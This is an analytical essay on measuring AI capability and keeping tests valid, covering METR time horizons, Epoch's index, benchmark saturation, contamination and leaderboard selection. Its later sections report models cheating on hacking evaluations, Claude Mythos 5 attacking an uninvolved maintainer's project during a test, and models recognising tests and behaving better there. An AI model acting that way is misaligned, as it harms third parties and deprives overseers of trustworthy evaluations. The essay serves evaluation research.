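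METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

P is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and β is the slope, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so *h* is the "50% horizon". The slope averaged roughly 0.6 in METR's original data, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, each doubling of a task's length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.8.

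Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task length *t* at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is where 0.6 × log₂(120/*t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Then log₂(120/*t*) is about 2.31, 120/*t* is about 5, and *t* is about 24 minutes. The table adds a second hypothetical model with a shorter 50% horizon and a steeper slope.

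| Success rate required | Model A (slope 0.6) | Model B (slope 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 9.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 3.7 minutes |

Model A is ahead at a 50% success rate and behind at every other rate, so the success rate has to be part of the unit. A headline that called it "a two-hour model" would be like a price tag without "per pound" or "per kilogram" on it.

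Even then, "80%" has two meanings. *Typical* success is how often the model solves a task of average difficulty for its length, and *marginal* success is how often it solves a task picked at random from those of that length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that the two differ because very hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones push it up. Success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

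A hospital or a bank would probably care most about the 99% row, which is the hardest to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

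### How firm is a human hour?

The time horizon is measured against about 230 tasks and the people who attempted them. In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much the results depend on that collection and on the curve. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst replaced the model's real results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, its horizon fell to 9 hours.

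The drop comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks, which forced the curve to be shallow. Without those failures the curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The arithmetic is sound, but the 50% horizon does not behave like a length, because it can fall when failures are removed.

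Other choices matter as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The particular tasks in the collection can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are noisy too, with 80% of individual attempts falling within about three times the estimated true length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased towards METR's own peers, and the tasks contrived.

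METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the ratio between any two of them is still right. This helps forecasters more than regulators, because a legal threshold depends on the horizon itself.

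Equal ratios between time horizons can represent unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

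Hours of software work also don't convert into hours of other work. In its 2025 comparison, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for coding and science questions. Questions about longer videos were barely harder than questions about shorter ones, and METR concluded that a time horizon might not be the right measure for them.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

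Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google have reported for their own research work. At 80% success, the benchmark figures are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to inflated benchmark results. Part of it may come from his estimates, which convert scores on another scale into hours. But ratios that large suggest that an "hour" of tidy, self-contained work is not the same unit as an "hour" of a company's own research.

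### An index pinned to two models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, which came out of educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the standard formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of θ, *b* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once. As Epoch AI describes it, models are rated more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks are rated more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Some league tables similarly rate teams by the strength of the opponents they beat.

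The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − *b* unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves *a*(θ − *b*) unchanged. The predicted scores are the same in each case, so somebody has to choose the zero and the size of the unit.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the calculation put the two models at, say, 0.5 and 2.5, multiplying by 10 and adding 125 would convert those values to 130 and 150. A third model at 3.0 would move to 155. A benchmark's difficulty would move from 2 to 145, and its slope would be divided by 10, from 1.2 to 0.12. The third model's expected score on that benchmark would stay at 77%.

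Celsius did much the same with freezing and boiling water. Water, though, is available everywhere, and its freezing and boiling points don't depend on which other liquids people have tested. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and warns that a model's value may shift when new results for other models arrive. It also notes that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its field.

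What a difference between two values means depends on the test, even though differences are supposed to be comparable across the whole scale. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
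| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The weaker model does worse on ARC-AGI and the stronger one does worse on WeirdML, so which benchmark is harder depends on the model. Ten more points of capability multiply the odds of success by about 2 on one benchmark and about 8 on the other. A stricter version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives every item the same slope, so ten points multiply the odds by the same factor on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, explains why some theorists regard only the Rasch model as measurement, because under it the comparison between two test-takers doesn't depend on which questions they answered. Real benchmarks have different slopes, so they don't fit the Rasch model.

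Epoch AI has also tried leading models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the group's standard for employees. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high index value whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

### Measuring against the whole human race

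Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that an index built from AI models has a very volatile reference point because the models keep changing. They object equally to "human level", which often means the level of whichever students or crowd workers were easy to recruit. They want the reference point to be the whole world population.

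Their method begins by rating each test question on 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning or attention. The level of a question then depends on the share *p* of the world's people who could answer it:

L = −log_B(*p*)

With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 could answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each kind of demand so that the levels match across demands. A claim that a model reasons at level 2 would then refer to the same rarity among humans whatever test is used.

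Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use results from published tests, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model these results and a description of the test-takers, and ask it to predict how the world population would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. If 30% of a group of pupils answered a question correctly, the model might estimate that 10% of the world population would, which puts the question at level 1. An estimate of 5% would put it at level 1.3.

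They checked the method by predicting a full group's results from a subgroup's, and reported low errors for the best version. That is encouraging, but people who sat the same test resemble one another more than they resemble the billions who never sat one. Using an AI to calibrate a scale for AI is also awkward, particularly if later models would give different estimates.

The scale has two other limits. Better schooling would raise *p* and lower a question's level even though the question hadn't changed, so users would have to fix a reference year, as economists do for prices. The scale also has a maximum level, which is 9.9 for a population of about 8 billion and a base of 10. Only one living person could answer a question at that level, and the formula gives no number for a question that nobody could answer. The scale is therefore weakest for the most advanced abilities, which are the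 ones that worry governments.

| Candidate | What fixes the unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | A count of arithmetic | Data, methods and everything the model does afterwards |
| Percentage correct | One test and its scoring rule | Any link to other tests |
| Time horizon | Times of hired professionals on about 230 tasks | Other fields of work, messy work, high reliability |
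| Epoch's index | Two anchor models and a changing set of benchmarks | Specialised skills, and any meaning outside the comparison |
| Human-population level | Estimated success rates of the world's people | Abilities beyond the human range |

### Fields that did without a constant of nature

None of these is based on a physical constant like the speed of light, but neither are many useful units. Romero and colleagues argue that measurement scales usually rest more on agreement than on discovered facts, and engineering and medicine offer good examples.

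Hardness is defined by the procedure used to measure it. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of metal with a small force, then a much larger one, then the small one again, and measures how much deeper the cone has sunk. Every 0.002 mm takes one point off 100, so a cone that has sunk 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. A blunter cone or a hastier operator would change the result, so the written standard fixes the shape of the cone, the forces and the timing. Workshops check their machines on test blocks, which are pieces of metal whose hardness a calibration laboratory has already measured.

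The international vocabulary of metrology gives Rockwell C hardness as an example of a quantity that can be ranked but not added or multiplied. Steel at 60 is harder than steel at 30, but not twice as hard. Tables that convert Rockwell values to other hardness scales are approximate and differ between groups of metals. Engineers accept these limits because a buyer who specifies blades of at least 58 needs only the ranking.

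Medicine often defines a unit by a physical sample. In the early 1920s laboratories measured insulin by its effect on rabbits, which vary in their response. An international committee then had a batch of dried insulin prepared and defined the unit as the activity in an eighth of a milligram of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) now keeps many such reference preparations. In December 2020 it adopted one made from the pooled plasma of people who had recovered from Covid-19, so that laboratories with different antibody tests could report in the same units. When a batch runs low, laboratories in several countries test the old and new batches side by side, and WHO gives the new one a value that keeps the unit as steady as possible.

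An International Unit of insulin and an International Unit of vitamin D share only a name, and each substance needs its own reference sample. The need for a sample can be temporary. Once chemists could purify insulin, they could express its unit as a mass, about 0.035 mg for human insulin.

James Watt used horsepower to sell his steam engines, by telling mill owners how many horses an engine would replace. By the usual account, he reckoned that a horse walked a circle of 12-foot radius 2.4 times a minute while pulling with a force of 180 pounds. That comes to about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, which he rounded to 33,000. Few horses can keep that up all day, but the unit didn't depend on their doing so. Power is force times distance divided by time, whether a horse or an engine supplies it, so engineers could use the number without referring to horses. Continental engineers settled on a slightly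 smaller horsepower, and the two units convert exactly.

| Unit | What fixes it | What it needs | What would correspond in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell hardness | A procedure | A stable procedure and test blocks | A fixed way to run a test, and reference models with known scores |
| WHO biological units | A preserved sample | Stored samples and side-by-side comparisons between laboratories | Stored tasks and models, with old and new tests run together |
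| Horsepower | A round number for a physical quantity | A single quantity behind the familiar name | A time horizon that meant the same in every kind of work |

AI evaluators could copy the test block almost at once. Suppose several institutes agree on a set of hacking tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, and find that a certain open-weight model (one that anybody can download) scores 60%. A new laboratory runs that model first and gets 48%. Since the tasks are identical, the gap must come from either chance in the model's answers or a difference in the set-up, and the laboratory can tell which by repeating the run a few times. If its software is cutting off long answers, for example, the laboratory can find and fix that fault before testing a model whose score nobody knows.

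A reference model is better than a steel block in one respect, because its weights can be copied perfectly any number of times, while a block wears out as each test dents it. But the model's weights have to be available. Alampara and colleagues warn that a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only over the internet. Both of Epoch AI's anchors are closed models of this kind. If the companies withdraw them, their old scores will survive, but nobody will be able to run them on a new benchmark.

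A weak reference model also can't show whether a laboratory is eliciting a strong model's full ability. Institutes would need several reference models across the range of ability, and would have to add stronger ones as frontier models improved.

AI evaluation already has partial counterparts to WHO's side-by-side comparisons. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, raising the number of long ones from 14 to 31, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed somewhat. WHO would have tried to keep the old values. METR accepted the changes because it thought the new tasks were better. That was a reasonable choice for a research group, but it would cause trouble for a government that had written the old value into law.

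Two capability indexes need enough tests in common for their scores to be comparable. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index, with the same formula and name but with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the group, the links between the internal and public data are too sparse for Anthropic's values to be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

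The time horizon is appealing for the same reason as horsepower, because it describes a machine by the worker it might replace. Watt could define horsepower without reference to a horse because it measured a physical quantity, power. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity underlying hours of human work, and the large differences between kinds of work suggest that no single quantity may exist.

### The sceptics' reply

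Comparing capability with hardness may concede too much. Metals differ in many ways, but pressing a cone into them tests a fairly narrow property, while "capability" includes chemistry, persuasion, planning and much else. Perrier observes that physical measurement often relies on axioms such as the additivity of length. Two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. Nobody knows what it would mean to add reasoning to robustness, or even how to rank two systems when each is better at one of them.

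*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to every vertical axis used to chart AI capability. A score of 6 out of 10 doesn't make someone 50% better at maths than a score of 4. Ratings based on head-to-head contests, like those in chess, give the chance of winning, not an amount of ability. Epoch AI's index, like IQ, gets its equal steps from assumptions in the statistical model. A different curve could fit the same scores about as well but stretch part of the scale, so an upward bend in a graph may come from the choice of curve rather than from faster progress.

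It is also unclear whether difficulty is the same sort of thing for people and machines, and the evidence is mixed. METR found that human time predicted difficulty for AI well in competitive programming. But it found no clear relationship between the two when it ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions about videos, even after counting only the relevant parts of each clip. On a set of graduate-level science questions, human time no longer predicted which ones the best models would miss. Romero and colleagues reply that human and machine errors are correlated once researchers find a good measure of difficulty, and cite work on addition and anagrams. Both findings can be true, since a measure of difficulty that works for addition may not work for videos.

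The sceptics argue persuasively against a single unit for everything, and against claims that AI has become "twice as capable". Their case against narrow scales used as thresholds is weaker. A ranking is enough for the buyer of blades, and it is also enough for a rule that a developer must take extra precautions if its model outperforms a given reference model on a given set of hacking tasks.

A test's ranking of models still has to match how they rank outside the test. Alampara and colleagues distinguish measurements of properties that exist independently, such as mass, from "pragmatic" measurements, such as credit scores, which people construct to help with decisions. Lenders judge a credit score by whether people with low scores default more often, not by whether creditworthiness is a real quantity. By the same standard, a scale of hacking ability would be justified if it predicted which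 models could break into real networks, and a government could check that with realistic exercises before giving the scale legal force.

### What evaluators can fix now

NIST's AI centre still treats the main problem as open. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists how to "compare or combine the results of different AI evaluations" among the centre's research questions. It also says that many evaluations come without a precise statement of what was measured. The second problem is much easier to fix than the first, and fixing it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

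Evaluators could report every time horizon with the required success rate, the field of work, the version of the task collection and a range. "Two hours" would become "120 minutes at 50% and 24 minutes at 80%, on version 1.1 of the software tasks, with a likely range of 60 to 240 minutes at 50%". This is clumsier, but readers need these details to interpret the number, just as they need the scale letter to interpret a Rockwell hardness result. Alampara and colleagues propose "evaluation cards" that would record such choices in a standard layout.

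Uncertainty in the measurements affects safety as well as scientific practice. If a government wanted precautions to begin at a horizon of 8 hours and measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, it would have to act at a measured 4 hours to be reasonably sure of catching every model in time, and some developers would take precautions they didn't need. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls for better AI metrology partly because less uncertainty would reduce the need for such large safety margins.

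| Standards bodies could settle now | Nobody can settle yet |
|---|---|
| Tools, attempts, time limits and marking for a particular test | One number for general capability |
| The details that every published result must include | Exact conversion between tests or fields |
| How to state uncertainty, including the choice of tasks and the noise in human times | Equal steps of ability along a scale |
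| Reference models for checking a laboratory's set-up | Whether human difficulty is a sound guide for the most capable models |
| Side-by-side runs when one test replaces another | How well most test results predict harm outside the test |

Research may move some entries from the right-hand column to the left, as chemistry did for insulin. But laboratory research will probably never establish a conversion between different kinds of danger. A government that regulates both hacking and biological weapons has to decide what level of danger from one calls for the same precautions as a given level from the other. Better measurement can inform that decision, but it also depends on how bad people think each harm would be.

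## Whether a test stays valid once it is compulsory

When India's Parliament made the metre compulsory, the law did not change the length of the cloth being measured. But a compulsory AI benchmark could lose its value in four ways, all of which already affect voluntary tests. The best models may all score near the top (saturation), or their training data may have included the answers (contamination). Developers may train or select a model for a particular test. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

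### The eighteen-month life of a coding benchmark

OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure how well models repair software. Its 500 problems came from 12 public Python projects. For each one, the model gets the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a repair. It succeeds only if the repair passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tests sometimes rejected correct answers. OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500. AI developers were soon quoting their scores on it whenever they released a model.

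On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It picked 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description left out.

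Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. That left the leader almost no room to improve legitimately.

A model could pass that limit by remembering answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

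OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or descriptions word for word, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. Their training data had clearly included some of the answers, although OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

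OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and also competed on it, so the company was hardly a neutral judge of when to retire it. But OpenAI published examples that others could check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### How quickly tests stop separating the leaders

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that chance could explain the differences. Their index is

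S = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the test no longer distinguishes the leading models.

Suppose the best model on a 400-question test scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues count the 400 questions as 20, the square root, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. The standard error of the two-point gap is about 9 percentage points, so R is 0.22 and S is 0.95, which they class as very high. If the fifth-best model scored 80%, S would be 0.29, which they class as low.

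By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

Without the square root, all 400 questions would count, and S in the first example would drop from 0.95 to 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index this way for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. It is therefore safer to conclude that many benchmarks lose their value within two years than that nearly half do.

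Saturation may mean only that models have mastered a task. When a test of dangerous abilities saturates, though, a developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence of safety, and a score near the maximum doesn't show how much further the ability goes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated. The company still rated that risk as low, but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

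### Training and choosing models for a test

Developers can raise a score without seeing the questions in advance. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ask their own question and choose the better of two anonymous answers, so there is no answer key to leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard's organisers had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had as many as 27 versions on the leaderboard in one month before it released Llama 4.

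Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and chance shifts each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average, whereas a company that enters one version has an even chance of being rated too high or too low.

Training on leaderboard data can also improve a model's results. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on questions typical of the leaderboard. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers suspect that companies have been adapting their models to the leaderboard more than improving them in general. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

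AI companies report results on safety tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these tests.

Models sometimes learn unintended shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking, then got round the test using the reasoning ability the test was supposed to measure.

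### When a model recognises the test

A compulsory test can lose its validity when the product can recognise it, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. American and European regulators required a laboratory exhaust test before a car could go on sale, in which the car followed a published pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test and use their full pollution controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015, said the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

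The emissions test failed because Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during it, even though regulators could measure nitrogen oxides accurately and a gram is the same in a laboratory as on a motorway. Even a perfect unit of AI capability would therefore not be enough to keep a compulsory test valid. A further difficulty is that an AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately.

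AISI (2026) had to consider this when it investigated an incident in one of its own hacking tests. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, though the attack caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with several models in a simulation without internet access. Newer Anthropic models behaved better, and Opus 5.5 produced no attacks. But the newer models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, which generally led them not to attack.

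Järviniemi and colleagues think test recognition may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or test recognition. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

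A regulator could see measured misbehaviour fall only because models have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model faces 1,000 simulated situations, recognises 400 as tests and behaves well in all of those. It misbehaves in 5% of the other 600, which is 30 cases, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3%. Its successor recognises 800, behaves well in all of those and misbehaves in 5% of the other 200, which is 10 cases, so its measured rate is 1%. Both models would still misbehave 5% of the time in real use if they never suspected a test there.

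Asking models about their intentions is no substitute for observing what they do. Once Järviniemi and colleagues had added enough evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked when it resumed the task, so a compulsory questionnaire would have missed the problem.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often models recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. For later models, Anthropic also examined their internal activity and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives these shares as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.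 These four figures suggest a rise, but the 9% comes from a different method. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It is also difficult to measure whether a model recognizes a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects this well in one model can work little better than chance on another.

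### How far METR trusted the methods

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

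Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A regulator who accepted METR's reasoning could be fairly comfortable about the models of July 2026 but would have to start again with more capable ones.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model has said it is in a simulation. A bad result can therefore still justify action. A good result from a model that recognises tests is much less reassuring, yet it would count as proof under a compulsory pass mark.

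### A slow law and a short-lived test

| Change | Time taken |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, from launch to OpenAI's retirement of it | 1.5 years |
| Illinois's AI audits, from signature to the start of the requirement | About 1.5 years |
| India, from the compulsory Act to metric trade | 5 to 8 years |
| Australia, from the Act to the last legal change | 18 years |
| France, from the first compulsory law to effective use | 45 years |

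The metre was as useful in 1840 as in 1795, so France lost time by delaying but didn't end up with a worse unit. An AI law can't wait that long, because a test it names may go out of date. If Illinois had named a leading benchmark when the governor signed its law, that benchmark would have been at least as old by the first audits as SWE-bench Verified was when OpenAI dropped it.

A test required by law can stay in force for many years after it stops being useful. Car makers could lawfully tune their cars to the gentle pattern of speeds in Europe's old laboratory emissions test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. The European Union didn't start replacing the test until 2017.

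Developers used SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena voluntarily, so compulsion can't explain why the first stopped being useful or why the second became distorted. Compulsion would make scores matter more to developers, though the effect would be smaller if they only had to report them.

A law can also discourage cheating in ways that a leaderboard can't. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every result and limit private entries. A regulator could require developers to disclose every attempt at an official test, wherever they made it, and fine those that hid any. Volkswagen's deception eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but regulators caught it only after researchers had tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

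### Secret questions and regular renewal

Testers can keep their questions secret, as American agencies plan to do with their hacking test. Secrecy makes memorisation harder, and testers can compare scores from year to year as long as they keep the same questions. But developers can still practise on similar questions, and models can still improve until they all score near the top. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, although only four in their sample were private.

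Keeping a test secret is also hard, because a tester who sends questions to a model running on its developer's computers is sending them to the developer too. Faults are also harder to find in a secret test. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but its faults came to light only after wider use and another audit. OpenAI favours having more tests written privately but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

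Another solution is to replace the questions on a schedule and run the old and new tests side by side for a time. Suppose four models take both:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 45% |
| C | 80% | 60% |
| D | 85% | 45% |

For the first three models, every 10 points on the old test correspond to 15 on the new one. A legal threshold of 75% on the old test would therefore become 52.5% on the new one. Model D should have scored 67.5% on the new test but scored only 45%. It may have memorised old answers, or the new test may measure something slightly different. Testers need to find out which, because including Model D in the conversion would distort the threshold for everyone.

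Conversion errors also accumulate. If each conversion could be wrong by 4 points on the original scale, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty after four renewals is 4 × √4, or 8 points. With yearly renewals, a regulator could still compare this year's models with last year's but would struggle to compare them with models from a decade ago. Testers could keep some old questions in each new version to make the conversions more accurate, but those questions would have the most time to leak.

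Side-by-side runs also need models that stay available. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, which made the rankings less reliable.

When the European Union changed its car emissions test, it used an overlap from 2017 to 2020. Officials used each car's results on the new test to calculate what it would have emitted on the old one, so that the existing limits on carbon dioxide could stay in force. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some manufacturers were reporting inflated emissions on the new test. Future targets were to be percentage cuts from those figures, so higher figures would make the targets easier to meet. A government that uses an overlap to set new AI thresholds would give developers a similar reason to influence the conversion.

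### Procedures and independent testers

A law could specify a testing procedure instead of a particular benchmark. It might require developers to test their models on the current version of a benchmark chosen by a public institute, under fixed rules for tools, attempts and reporting. The institute could then withdraw a version that was no longer useful without waiting for a new law. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide at the design stage how they will revise or retire a test once it stops distinguishing between the best models.

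Developers would then have less notice of what they must pass, and officials would gain a power over releases that legislators might prefer to keep for themselves. Scores from different years would be comparable only if the institute also paid for the overlaps. A procedure can also become obsolete or predictable. Volkswagen's software could recognise Europe's old car test because every car followed the same procedure.

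A tester can vary the conditions to make a test harder to recognise, but the results then become harder to repeat. When Europe added road tests for emissions in 2017, it at first let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in those tests, partly because portable instruments are less precise. AI regulators who use more varied tests may likewise have to accept wider margins of error.

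Independent testers can stop a developer from publishing only its best results if they have enough access. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the text, though METR approved the final version. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

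Wider access has not made all the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But outsiders comparing that assessment with a later one will have to rely largely on METR's judgement, because they can't examine the redacted evidence themselves.

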